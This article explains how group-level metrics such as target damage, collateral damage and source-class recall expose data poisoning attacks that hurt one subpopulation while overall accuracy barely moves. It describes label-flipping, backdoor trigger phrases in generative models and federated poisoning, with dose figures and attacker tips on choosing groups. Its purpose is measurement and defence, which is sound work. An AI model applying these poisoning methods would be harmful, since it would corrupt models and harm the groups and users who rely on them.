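# Evaluation metrics that reveal attacks on a subset of the data

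## Accuracy, groups and the kinds of attack

Group-level evaluation means scoring a machine-learning model separately on different parts of its test data, as well as on the whole. It can reveal when a model does well on average but badly on people, products or topics that are rare in the data. It can also help expose attacks. Someone who can tamper with a model's training data can make it fail on one chosen part of its inputs and work normally everywhere else, and the overall score may barely change.

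### Scoring a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or cat, dog or lorry for a photograph. Developers collect examples, label each with its correct class, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. These examples are the training data. The developers then measure the model's performance on test data, a separate set of labelled examples not used in training, because a model can reproduce the labels of its training examples and still be poor on new ones.

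The most common metric is accuracy, the fraction of test items that the model labels correctly. It is an aggregate score for the whole test set. A confusion matrix keeps more detail, in a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell counts the items with that combination. For example, a hypothetical security scanner might be tested on 1,000 files, of which 900 are harmless, 20 are ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files and demand payment) and 80 are other malware.

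| True class | Labelled harmless | Labelled other malware | Labelled ransomware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 890 | 10 | 0 | 900 |
| Other malware | 6 | 72 | 2 | 80 |
| Ransomware | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 911 | 85 | 4 | 1,000 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. There are 890 + 72 + 2 = 964 of them, so the accuracy is 96.4%.

Recall and precision describe one class at a time. Recall is the fraction of items truly in the class that the model labels correctly, calculated along a row: 890 of 900 for harmless files (98.9%), 72 of 80 for other malware (90%), and 2 of 20 for ransomware (10%). Precision is the fraction of items given the class's label that truly belong to it, calculated down a column. For ransomware it is 2 of 4 (50%). Neither number is much use alone. A scanner that labelled every file as ransomware would have a ransomware recall of 100% but a precision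 of 2%.

The matrix also shows which classes the scanner confused, and that can matter as much as the number of errors. The three ransomware files that it classified as other malware would probably still be quarantined, but the fifteen that it classified as harmless would run.

A class is one kind of group, but many groups contain inputs from several classes. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) uses census records, among other data, where the classes are incomes above and below $50,000 a year and the groups are combinations of education, race and gender. No row of the confusion matrix corresponds to such a group, so an evaluator needs a rule that picks out its members. The paper formalises this rule as a filter function, which returns 1 for an input inside the group and 0 for any other. The rule can match recorded attributes or use clustering, which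 automatically gathers inputs that the model represents in similar ways. The natural score is the accuracy on the inputs for which the filter returns 1.

### What poisoning changes in the data

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. The first known example dates to 2006, when researchers devised an attack on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. Attackers have an opportunity because the people who train a model have rarely produced all of its data. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that anyone with a handful of Reddit accounts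 could have added pages to such a collection. Spam filters are also exposed. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) gives the example of a filter that learns from the mail users receive. Spammers send it spam padded with innocent words, and a filter trained on those messages gets worse at separating spam from ordinary mail.

The simplest form is label flipping, in which the examples themselves look normal and only their labels are wrong. Suppose the scanner's training data contain 300 files from one family of ransomware. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can alter records already in the dataset. At an attack strength of 2 (two poisoned examples for every clean one), this attacker would relabel 200 of the files as harmless and leave 100 correctly labeled. Jagielski and colleagues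 consider an attacker who can only add records. At the same strength, this attacker would add 600 files from the family, all labeled harmless, to the 300 correctly labeled ones.

It is easiest to see why this works with an idealised learner that gives every member of a group the most common label in that group. Gupta and colleagues base their proof on such a learner. Once more than half of a group's labels are wrong, it mislabels the whole group, including new members that the attacker never saw. Real networks only approximate this behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues found that some groups were hard to attack, and that even two poisoned examples for each clean one did not reduce any group's accuracy to zero.

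Label flipping requires some control over labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in malware detection where attackers lack that control, because anyone can submit a file to a shared platform but antivirus signatures or some other outside method supplies its label. The attacker then has to alter the content of the files instead, which researchers call clean-label poisoning.

### Four goals, told apart by what should fail

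Attackers who use the same technique can have different goals. Jagielski and colleagues describe each kind of attack by the inputs on which the attacker wants the model to fail and the inputs on which the attacker wants it to work as before.

| Attack | Inputs that should fail | Inputs that should still work | Does the attacker alter inputs after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | All of them | None in particular | No |
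| Targeted | A few specific inputs, picked in advance | Everything else | No |
| Subpopulation | Any ordinary input from a chosen group | Everything outside the group | No |
| Backdoor | Any input that carries the attacker's trigger | All ordinary inputs | Yes |

An availability attack on the scanner would make it useless for every file. A targeted attack would get one particular program past it, and the attacker must have that program while preparing the poison. An attack on a subpopulation, or group, would get a whole family of ransomware past it, including versions that nobody has written yet. Jagielski and colleagues therefore measure their attacks on test items that the attacker did not have, which earlier work on targeted poisoning did not need to do. The distinction between targeted and subpopulation attacks is not always clear. Rose and colleagues define their groups as fixed sets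 of points and concede that their experiments could technically count as targeted attacks, but they prefer the group description because their attack does not aim at any particular point.

A backdoor attack also requires work after training. The poisoned examples contain a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in the corner of an image, and the model misbehaves when the trigger appears in a new input, so the attacker has to put it there. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. An attack on a group doesn't need control over the inputs, because ordinary users supply the ones on which the model fails.

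The filter function distinguishes three of these goals by how many inputs it selects. It selects one input or a handful in a targeted attack, every input in an availability attack, and a number in between in a subpopulation attack. A backdoor attack does not fit on this scale because the inputs it makes the model fail on are modified.

Attacks on groups have happened outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. It took place at VirusTotal, a service that pools information about malicious files. Somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform to make the system misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues do not call this a subpopulation attack, but it fits the definition because it targeted one family of files and could leave the rest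 of the service unaffected.

### Where the NIST taxonomy and the papers part ways

NIST's terms are the closest thing to a standard, and its March 2025 edition divides the field differently. Vassilev and colleagues first divide attacks on predictive models by the attacker's objective: breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity (making it produce the outputs the attacker wants), or compromising privacy. Targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning both violate integrity. NIST also defines availability attacks more broadly than the research papers do, including those that only make a model slow or expensive to run.

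The NIST taxonomy covers subpopulation attacks in a short passage under targeted poisoning, with no heading of their own and no entry in the index of attack types. NIST announced in June 2025 that the first page of that index contains an error, so anyone copying its identifiers should check for a correction. The glossary defines a targeted poisoning attack as one that changes the prediction on "a small number of targeted samples", which is an awkward fit for subpopulation attacks because a group can have thousands of members. Jagielski and colleagues had earlier placed the attack between targeted and availability attacks. Alina Oprea is an author of both documents, so the difference probably comes from the need to keep the taxonomy compact more than from a disagreement.

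The papers also classify and name attacks differently. Gupta and colleagues treat backdoors as a prominent example of targeted attacks, while NIST and Jagielski and colleagues treat the two as separate categories. Rose and colleagues call availability attacks "indiscriminate", and Gupta and colleagues also use "untargeted".

Backdoors and targeted poisoning are harder to tell apart in NIST's chapter on generative models, which produce text or images. Its example of a backdoor is a phrase that unlocks forbidden behaviour, and its example of targeted poisoning is a model that summarises badly whenever a query contains a particular trigger word. Both depend on a word in the input, but they seem to differ in who types it. If the word is a secret string that only the attacker would use, the attack is a backdoor in the usual sense. If it is a company's name, the queries containing it come from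 ordinary users and form a group like any other. A claim that a model resists "targeted poisoning" therefore means little without a description of the inputs the attack was meant to spoil.

### High overall accuracy, with and without an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can generally detect availability poisoning, which degrades a model for all users, by monitoring standard metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, because the drop is large. They would then fix or withhold the model, and a gang trying to get ransomware past a malware scanner gains nothing if the vendor withdraws the scanner. Gupta and colleagues say that targeted attackers keep accuracy high on the rest of the data to avoid detection. An attacker targeting a group therefore aims to cause high target damage (the rise in error inside the group) and low collateral damage (the rise in error outside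 it).

Attacking a single group also takes little poisoned data. Jagielski and colleagues wrote in 2020 that availability and backdoor attacks needed control of a fairly large share of the training data, such as 10% or 20%. The amount of poisoned data in their own attack scales with the size of the targeted group. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, adding 126 images to a training set of 25,000, or about 0.5%, raised the error on one group by about 74 percentage points. The comparison is now out of date, at least for generative models, for which Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning attacks that need only a relatively small part of the dataset.

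Vassilev and colleagues also cite an attack in which a malicious supplier manipulates the random numbers used during training to lower the accuracy, precision or recall of chosen classes. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this attack.

The same pattern appears in models that nobody has attacked. Large datasets tend to have a long tail of many kinds of input that each appear only a few times, and models may be inaccurate on groups in the tail. Gupta and colleagues draw here on theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman, in which many groups have just one example in the training data, and a model must memorise such examples to do well on the groups they come from.

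Honest labelling mistakes can have the same effect as a poisoning attack. If the analysts who labelled those 300 ransomware files had mistaken 200 of them for harmless installers, the training data could be identical to the data after a label-flipping attack, and the resulting model could be the same apart from the randomness of training.

Updating a model can also harm a subset of the data. Developers often delete some of a finished model's internal numbers (pruning) or store them less precisely (quantization) to reduce the computing resources it needs. Gupta and colleagues report experiments by Sara Hooker and others in which pruning disproportionately harmed unusual items while overall accuracy held, and more aggressive pruning increased the disproportion. Quantized models showed a similar pattern. Attackers can also exploit updates. VirusTotal's system and Google's Gmail spam filter both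 learned continuously from newly received samples. Attackers relied on this, and sent millions of emails to try to poison the Gmail filter.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only deliberate attacks, but test scores alone do not show whether a failure was deliberate or accidental. Poisoning, careless labelling or clumsy pruning could each produce a ransomware row of 15, 3 and 2 in the scanner's confusion matrix, and an investigator would need the history of the data and the model to find out which was the cause.

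## Why an average hides the failure of a small group

The hypothetical malware scanner recognised 2 of 20 ransomware files and still scored 96.4%. Accuracy is an average over all the test files, so failing on one group can lower it by at most that group's share of the files.

### The identity

Take a test set of n items and a group with test share β, the fraction of the items that belong to it. Suppose the model is right on a fraction G of the group and a fraction O of everything outside it. It then gets β × n × G items right inside the group and (1 − β) × n × O outside. Adding these and dividing by n gives the accuracy:

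accuracy = β × G + (1 − β) × O

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average in which the weight of each part is its size. Now score a second model, perhaps one trained on poisoned data, on the same items. β has not changed, so subtracting the first model's equation from the second's leaves:

change in accuracy = β × (change inside the group) + (1 − β) × (change outside it)

Jagielski and colleagues judge an attack by its target damage and collateral damage, which are the two changes with their signs reversed. An attack that does high target damage and little collateral damage puts nearly all its harm into the small group's term, which has little weight in the average.

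Accuracy on the group cannot fall below zero, so an attack can lower it by at most G, its value before the attack. If the group makes up a fraction β of the test set, it can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most β × G. Since G is at most 100%, this drop is never more than β. A group that is 3% of the test set can lower overall accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, or 1.2 points if the model was right on only 40% of the group before the attack.

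This limit applies only to the group's own contribution, and any damage to the rest of the data adds to it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a case in which flipped labels hurt every class. With 20% of the training data poisoned, a logistic regression model (a simple linear classifier) lost 7.05 points of accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 7.16 points of macro-F1, a score that counts every class equally. The two scores fell by similar amounts because the damage was spread across the classes, so accuracy alone would have been enough to catch it.

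### Cars, buses and trucks

Suppose a classifier identifies passing vehicles, and its developers test it on 10,000 of them. An attacker poisons the training data so that the model labels trucks as cars, without changing how it classifies other vehicles.

| Class | Test items | Recall before | Correct before | Recall after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 8,500 | 95% | 8,075 | 95% | 8,075 |
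| Buses | 1,200 | 85% | 1,020 | 85% | 1,020 |
| Trucks | 300 | 80% | 240 | 5% | 15 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 9,335 | | 9,110 |

Overall accuracy falls only from 93.35% to 91.10%, even though the model has almost stopped recognising trucks. The identity gives the same 2.25-point drop, because trucks make up 3% of the examples and accuracy on them fell by 75 points.

If the recall for cars also rises, from 95% to 98%, the model gets 8,330 cars right, and the total becomes 8,330 + 1,020 + 15 = 9,365. Accuracy is now 93.65%, higher than before the attack. The drop in truck recall still subtracts 2.25 points, but the rise in car recall adds 2.55. A car recall of about 97.65% would have canceled the loss.

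The identity holds only if both models are tested on the same mix of vehicles. β changes from month to month if a developer scores each month's traffic as it arrives. If trucks doubled to 6% of the traffic, the unpoisoned model's accuracy would fall by about 0.4 points because trucks are harder than other vehicles. A month with fewer trucks would raise accuracy and hide part of a real loss.

### When the fall goes unseen

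In the plain version of the example, the average does not hide the failure from anyone who compares the new score with the old one. The score falls by 2.25 points, which is 225 extra errors on 10,000 vehicles. A different sample of 10,000 vehicles would have given a slightly different score, but the standard error is only about 0.25 points (the square root of 0.9335 × 0.0665 / 10,000). The fall is nine times as large, so anyone who compared the scores would have good reason to look for the extra errors. The comparison fails in four different circumstances.

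If the test set has 20 trucks instead of 300, the same collapse removes only 15 correct answers. That lowers accuracy by 0.15 points, which is less than the standard error. At this level of accuracy, the fall reaches two standard errors only when the test set has about 67 trucks. A larger test set helps because the standard error shrinks with the square root of its size. With a million vehicles and the same 0.2% share of trucks, the standard error is 0.025 points, so a fall of 0.15 points is six standard errors. But few groups that matter to an attacker have that much labelled data. A test set might contain only a handful of items from a single family of ransomware or from the customers of one small bank.

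Gains elsewhere may offset the loss, as the better car recall did. The poison itself can produce such gains, because training on trucks labelled as cars makes a model more likely to answer "car", and it may then get right some cars that it used to call trucks. This would not usually add three points, since the model would need to have mistaken a great many cars for trucks before. Ordinary updates are a more likely source. Developers retrain a model because they have more data or a better method, and they expect the score to rise. If an attacker has poisoned the new data, the developers see a smaller improvement than they could have had, but they can't tell from the accuracy how large it should have been. A bigger test set doesn't help, because the average really has gone up.

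Scores may also vary between training runs by more than the 2.25-point fall. A neural network starts from random numbers and sees the training examples in a random order, so training twice on identical data gives two different models. How much their scores differ depends heavily on the set-up. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, and scored every network on the same 10,000 images. He also fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model, 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a current model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. The table compares the 2.25-point fall with the variation in each set-up.

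| What the researchers trained | Standard deviation between runs | The 2.25-point fall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 64 passes through the data | 0.15 points | 15 |
| Same classifier, 4 passes | 0.56 points | 4 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 points | 1 |
| Language model, fine-tuned to reason in Greek | 4.4 points | 0.5 |

The truck attack's 2.25-point fall would have stood out immediately with the longest image training, where the best and worst of 60,000 networks differed by only 1.4 points. The same fall in the Greek model would not be evidence of an attack, because that model's score varied by more than this with no change to the data. Two of its three runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, a gap of 7.7 points. By Kirouane and Petrocheilos's formula, reliably detecting a 2.25-point difference takes about 80 training runs with the suspect data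 and 80 without. They could not do even the 11 runs per side needed to detect their own largest effect.

More test data does not always solve this problem. Jordan separated the variation caused by a finite test set from real differences in quality between networks. With long training, nearly all the variation came from the finite test set, and the networks differed in true accuracy by only about 0.03 points. After 4 passes, the real differences had a standard deviation of about 0.52 points, and for BERT-large it was about 2.08. In either of the last two cases, a developer could test on a million items and still not know whether a 0.15-point drop came from an attack or from the random seed.

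Kirouane and Petrocheilos also saw recall for one group collapse by chance, with no attacker involved. In one of their set-ups, changing the seed cut recall for logic questions whose correct answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3% and did not affect the other classes. A subpopulation attack would look much the same.

A fixed pass mark can also hide the failure. Suppose the developers release any model that scores at least 90%. The clean model passes with 93.35% and the poisoned one with 91.10%, and nobody investigates the drop. An attack confined to trucks could never push the score below 90%. Trucks make up 3% of the test set and the clean model recognizes 80% of them, so missing them all would lower its score by only 2.4 points, to 90.95%. A simple remedy is to compare each new model with a trusted earlier version tested on the same items, and to investigate any unexplained fall even when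 the new model passes.

### Forty-eight flipped labels

A 2026 preprint by Harrison Dahme makes the strongest claim of this kind, that an attack on a small class is provably undetectable in the overall score. Dahme took about 9,600 traffic recordings from *MELAUDIS* (Parineh, 2024), sorted into six types of vehicle, and turned them into spectrograms, which are pictures of how the pitch and loudness of a sound change over time. He then trained a small image-recognition network on them. When he changed the labels of 48 truck clips, 0.5% of the records, to "car", the network classified about 96% of the test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, with no detectable change across three training runs.

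The paper is a preprint and may not have been peer reviewed. Dahme is partner and chief technology officer at the investment firm Hack VC, as he announced in *Why I’m Joining Hack VC as Partner and CTO*. Schwartz (2024), in *Hack VC has raised $77 million for an oversubscribed third blockchain fund*, describes the firm as a prominent crypto venture fund. As a defence, Dahme proposes a cryptographic record of where training data came from, which is close to what the firm invests in. None of this counts against the measurements, but it is relevant to the conclusions drawn from them.

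Most of the vehicles are cars, so a model that answered "car" for every clip would be about 84% accurate. It would also label every truck a car, even with no poison in its training data. The trained network's accuracy of 87.6% is less than four points higher, so the network may well have favored "car" before anyone changed the labels.

The preprint does not report the clean network's recall for trucks, which is the most important thing to know about the experiment. The attack success rate of 96% counts every truck that the poisoned network got wrong, including any that the clean network would also have got wrong. Trucks are about 3% of the data, so if the clean network had recognised 80% of them, a fall to about 4% should have lowered accuracy by around 2.3 points, to about 85.3%. If it had recognised only 10%, accuracy would have fallen by under 0.2 points, which variation among three runs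 could easily hide. Unchanged accuracy therefore means either that the network was already failing on most trucks, or that it improved on other vehicles by just enough to make up the difference. In the first case, the attack would be far less destructive than 96% suggests. The second is possible, but supporting it would require measuring the other classes.

Older work on vehicle sounds makes it plausible that an unpoisoned classifier would have low recall on trucks. *Classification of Vehicles Based on Audio Signals using Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2018) reports an unpoisoned classifier that identified 20 of 40 trucks correctly and mistook 11 for cars and 9 for buses. In *Improved Vehicle Sub-type Classification for Acoustic Traffic Monitoring* (2023), the network misclassified over 90% of the truck clips that human listeners had also got wrong, so some trucks may not sound like trucks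 on a recording. Both studies used different recordings and methods from Dahme's, so they can't show what Dahme's network did.

The number of flipped labels is another reason for suspicion. The attack flipped 48 labels among 9,600 clips, but there were only about 290 trucks, so it mislabelled roughly one truck in six. That is far below the majority of wrong labels at which the idealised learner of Gupta and colleagues fails, and the two poisoned examples per clean one that Jagielski and colleagues used. A network can easily stop recognising a rare class beside a very common one, but so complete a collapse from so few wrong labels still needs explaining. The network may have barely recognised trucks before the attack, or it may have been unusually fragile, and we would need the missing number to tell which.

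Dahme correctly proves that a complete attack on a class lowers accuracy by no more than the class's share, which is the limit derived above. He adds that for trucks this limit is smaller than the variation between training runs, and concludes that monitoring accuracy is "provably insufficient regardless of architecture or attack method". But he measured that variation on only one network and one test set. Three runs give only a rough estimate of it, and the table above shows that it depends on the architecture and the length of training. For the image classifier that Jordan trained for 64 passes, a 3-point fall would be twenty standard deviations.

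The limit also depends on the test share, which the developer chooses. Trucks may be 3% of the traffic and of the training data, but the test set doesn't have to use the same proportions. If it had equal numbers of all six vehicle types, β for trucks would be about 17%, and a fall in their recall from 80% to 4% would lower the accuracy by more than 12 points, which would make the same attack obvious from the accuracy alone.

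Dahme is right to advise against relying on accuracy on a naturally unbalanced test set to protect a rare class. However, the bound does not prove that an attack is invisible, which would require it to stay invisible for any test set and any amount of noise.

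## Measuring an attack inside and outside its target

Dahme's experiment does not include the clean network's recall for trucks, so we can't tell how much harm the attack did. The standard measures for attacks on groups include a comparison with a clean model. Jagielski and colleagues train one model on the poisoned data and another without the poison, then subtract the clean model's error from the poisoned model's error. They do this separately for the target group and for all other items.

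### Two differences in error

In their notation, D is the clean training data, Dp is the poison, and A is the learning algorithm, so A(D) is the clean model and A(D ∪ Dp) is the poisoned one. F is the filter function that picks out the group. For a new input x with correct label y:

target damage = E[ 1(A(D ∪ Dp)(x) ≠ y) − 1(A(D)(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 1 ]

collateral damage = E[ 1(A(D ∪ Dp)(x) ≠ y) − 1(A(D)(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 0 ]

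The symbol 1(...) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so it records whether a model got the item wrong. E is the average over new items, and the condition after the vertical bar restricts that average to items inside the group (F = 1) or outside it (F = 0).

In the vehicle example, the error on trucks rose from 20% to 95%, so the target damage is 75 points. If nothing else changes, the collateral damage is zero. If car recall also rises from 95% to 98%, the error on cars and buses together falls from 6.2% to 3.6%, and the collateral damage is −2.6 points. A negative value means the poisoned model does better than the clean one outside the target group.

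Subtracting the clean model's error matters because models do badly on many groups even without an attack. Rose and colleagues made 4,338 groups out of census records of people earning $50,000 or less, using combinations of up to three attributes such as type of work and level of education. Their clean classifier misclassified at least half the members of 1,602 groups. Measuring only the error after an attack would count all 1,602 as successes. Target damage counts only the increase in error, so it can't exceed 40 points for a group that the clean model gets 40% right.

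Both measures count every wrong answer equally. Jagielski and colleagues note that the definition can easily be changed to count only items the model puts into a class the attacker chose. That version might be better for the malware scanner, since labeling ransomware "harmless" is far more dangerous than labeling it "other malware".

Jagielski and colleagues compute the averages over unseen items, so they split each dataset into three parts. The developer trains on one part, the attacker prepares the poison from another, and the third is used only for scoring. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack that made a model misclassify a particular set of green car photographs. Its designers did not test it on other green cars, so the result does not show whether the model would fail on green cars in general.

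The formulas leave out the variation between training runs, so the difference between one poisoned model and one clean model is partly due to chance. Gupta and colleagues average over training runs in their formal definition of the attack, but they measure target damage by comparing a single poisoned model with a single clean one. An evaluator can reduce the effect of chance by training several models of each kind.

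### The same measures for groups of any size

The averaging identity from the previous section, with the signs reversed, links the two measures to the overall score:

fall in accuracy = β × target damage + (1 − β) × collateral damage

An availability attack targets all the data, so β is 1. Its target damage is the fall in accuracy, and it causes no collateral damage because no data lies outside the target. A targeted attack might aim at a single item in a test set of 10,000. If the clean model was right about that item, the target damage is 100 points when the attack works and 0 when it doesn't. Success on that item lowers overall accuracy by only 0.01 points, so any further fall must be collateral damage. Attacks on groups lie between these cases, and the truck attack, with a β of 3%, is much closer to the single-item case.

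The identity does not hold for backdoors, because their target damage is measured on altered inputs and their collateral damage on all the ordinary data, and no β relates the two.

### The original experiments

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attack on four datasets: CIFAR-10 photographs, UTKFace faces (where the model predicts gender), IMDB film reviews (where it predicts whether a review is positive or negative), and UCI Adult census records. They attacked both a small and a large model on every dataset except Adult. They made each large model by taking a network already trained on other data and continuing to train all of it. The large image network has 134 million parameters.

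They picked out some groups by annotation, such as race and age band for the faces, and others by sorting the items into 100 clusters. The clustering algorithm compared the internal representations that a neural network had computed for the items. On CIFAR-10, the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 32.7 points when the algorithm used the network's last layer, against 18.7 points when it used the images' raw pixels.

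The table gives the results of label flipping on clustered groups when the attacker added one poisoned item for each clean member. The damage figures are averages over the five groups that each attack hurt most.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Target damage (points) | Collateral damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 80.3% | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 86.3% | 61.6 | 1.3 |
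| UTKFace | Small | 84.6% | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace | Large | 96.3% | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB | Small | 88.9% | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB | Large | 91.3% | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult | Small | 83.7% | 34.3 | 1.4 |

Clustered groups were usually easier to damage than annotated ones. With two poisoned records for each clean one, the worst five clusters in the census data lost 36.7 points on average, while the worst five annotated groups lost 19.5. The clusters did not always mean much to a human reader. One cluster of faces was mainly older white men.

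The annotated groups are the ones that matter for fairness, and accuracy fell sharply for some of them, including from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school. On UTKFace, the model received only pixels, with no data on race or age, yet flipping labels within one demographic group still hurt that group. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to represent these demographics by itself.

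The two measures can also show how well a defence works. On UTKFace with the small model, Jagielski and colleagues tried activation clustering, which looks for suspicious clusters in the training data and deletes them. It found every poisoned example but deleted 25.7% of the training set. Target damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points, and collateral damage was 3.8 points. Spectral signatures, a defence that deletes statistical outliers, found 45% of the poison and raised target damage to 29.0 points.

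### Where the lost accuracy comes from

The attack caused more errors outside the target group than inside it, although its target damage of 61.6 points and collateral damage of 1.3 points suggest that nearly all the harm was inside.

The five groups in the CIFAR-10 result averaged about 181 members in a set of 25,000 images. Jagielski and colleagues do not give the groups' shares of the test set, but if the test images have the same mix, β is about 0.7%. Accuracy then falls by roughly 0.007 × 61.6 + 0.993 × 1.3, or 0.4 + 1.3 = 1.7 points. On the 10,000 test images, the poisoned model makes about 45 extra errors among the 72 images in the group and about 129 among the other 9,928, so about three quarters of the lost accuracy comes from outside the target.

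For the large face model, the attacked groups were smaller (about 38 faces in 7,000) and the collateral damage was 2.9 points. More than 90% of the estimated 3.1-point fall in overall accuracy therefore came from faces outside the attacked groups.

Jagielski and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as modest and focused on the target. It is focused in that the attack is far more likely to cause an error on an image in the target group than on one outside it. But a developer who noticed the 1.7-point fall in accuracy and checked the new errors one by one would mostly find images from outside the group. Comparing error rates across groups would identify the target much faster.

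We can't tell from the averages alone what caused the errors outside the group. Some are probably spillover, since the poison also affects images that resemble the group but fall just outside it. This is why Jagielski and colleagues warn attackers to choose a group that separates cleanly from the rest of the data. The rest may be ordinary variation between training runs, which would also explain why the small IMDB model did slightly better than its clean counterpart. Training a second clean model and comparing it with the first would show roughly how much apparent collateral damage arises without any poison.

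### The worst-hit groups are not typical

The damage figures in these experiments are for the worst-hit one, five or ten groups, usually out of 100. This is reasonable for studying what an attacker could do, because a real attacker can also pick the most promising group. But the figures give little information about the danger to a group that somebody cares about for other reasons.

The average loss shrinks quickly as more groups are included. For the large CIFAR-10 model, the worst group lost 73.8 points, the worst five lost 61.6 on average and the worst ten lost 51.8. The groups ranked sixth to tenth must therefore have lost about 42 points on average, and the other ninety or so presumably lost less. The selection was narrower still for the film reviews, because Jagielski and colleagues attacked only a sample of the clusters to save computing time.

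Picking the largest of many differences also picks up luck. Some of the results look as though luck played a part:

- The worst annotated group in the census data lost 46.7 points with one poisoned record per clean record, but only 25.0 with two.
- On UTKFace with the small model, the worst annotated group (people over 60 in the category that includes Latino and Middle Eastern faces) lost exactly 40 points at each of three strengths of attack. Its accuracy went from 100% to 60%, which could be two photographs out of five.
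- When the attacker clustered the CIFAR-10 images with a different network from the developer's, the worst ten groups lost 15.6, 15.5 and 15.9 points as the amount of poison quadrupled.

Jagielski and colleagues attribute the first kind of result to the unpredictability of training neural networks. They take the last as evidence that the attack still works, though less well, when the attacker doesn't know the developer's network. They may be right, but it is odd that the effect didn't depend on the amount of poison. Either the attack had already reached its full effect at the smallest amount, or something else, such as a difference between training runs, caused much of the 15 points.

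The main finding still holds. With the large IMDB model, damage to the worst group grew from 5.1 to 20.4 to 50.6 points as the dose increased, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller figures call for more caution.

A group can also be too small to measure. When Jagielski and colleagues split the data into 400 clusters, some clusters had no members in the test set. An attack on one of those clusters would cause no measurable damage to its target, even if it succeeded.

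### Attacking a whole class in federated learning

When the target group is a class, its target damage is the fall in that class's recall. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) measured this for federated learning in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of them, they train it on their own data, and the server averages the models they send back. The data never leave the participants' devices, so the server can't check the labels.

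Tolpegin and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images among 50 simulated participants, five of whom took part in each of 200 rounds. The malicious participants relabelled all their pictures of dogs as cats, making dogs the source class and cats the target class. The study measured the attack's success by source-class recall, the fraction of real dogs that the final model still recognises. This is class-oriented poisoning, in which the attacker chooses both the group to harm and the wrong label the model should give it.

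Without an attack, dog recall was 69.2%. It dropped by 3.2 points when 4% of the participants were malicious, by 25.4 points at 20%, by 49.5 points at 30%, and to zero at 40%. The idealised learner of Gupta and colleagues would have tolerated 40% of the labels being wrong.

In the last case, overall accuracy fell 3.9 points, from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs are a tenth of the test set, and misclassifying all of them would alone have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. The other nine classes must have offset about 3 points of that drop, so accuracy outside the target rose by about 3.4 points, which means the collateral damage was negative.

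Tolpegin and colleagues also report how each part of the data changed in a milder attack. They do not state the share of malicious participants for these results, though their default is 10%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Source-class recall | Target-class recall | Recall of the other eight classes, added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs relabelled as cats | −6.12 | +3.00 | +0.17 |
| Aeroplanes relabelled as birds | −6.28 | +1.58 | +0.34 |
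| Cars relabelled as trucks | −6.22 | +2.28 | +0.16 |

The gains go almost entirely to the target class. A clean model mistakes some cats for dogs, and a model that has learned to predict "cat" more often gets more of those right. In the milder dog attack, the gains offset about half of the lost recall. When 40% of participants are malicious, the gains offset about 44%, so the same mechanism could plausibly explain the missing 3 points, although the table doesn't cover that case.

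After the attack, the model labels more cats "cat", but it also gives that label to many dogs, so the label becomes less reliable and the model's handling of cats has not improved. Collateral damage does not measure this, because it groups items by their true class. A dog labelled "cat" counts as an error inside the target group and does not affect the score outside it. Someone who relies on the predicted label would also need the precision of "cat".

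Recall also depends on when it is measured. In one comparison, dog recall was 57.5% when the final round included at least one malicious participant and 73.1% when all its participants were honest. For coats in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%. When the attackers joined only the first 75 rounds, the model had usually recovered by the end. Good recall halfway through training doesn't guarantee good recall in the finished model, so evaluators should score the version that people will use.

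### Source-class recall in recent work

Source-class recall is still in use. *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence that learns in early rounds what honest participants' updates look like, then rejects later updates that look different. It reports source-class recall beside the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

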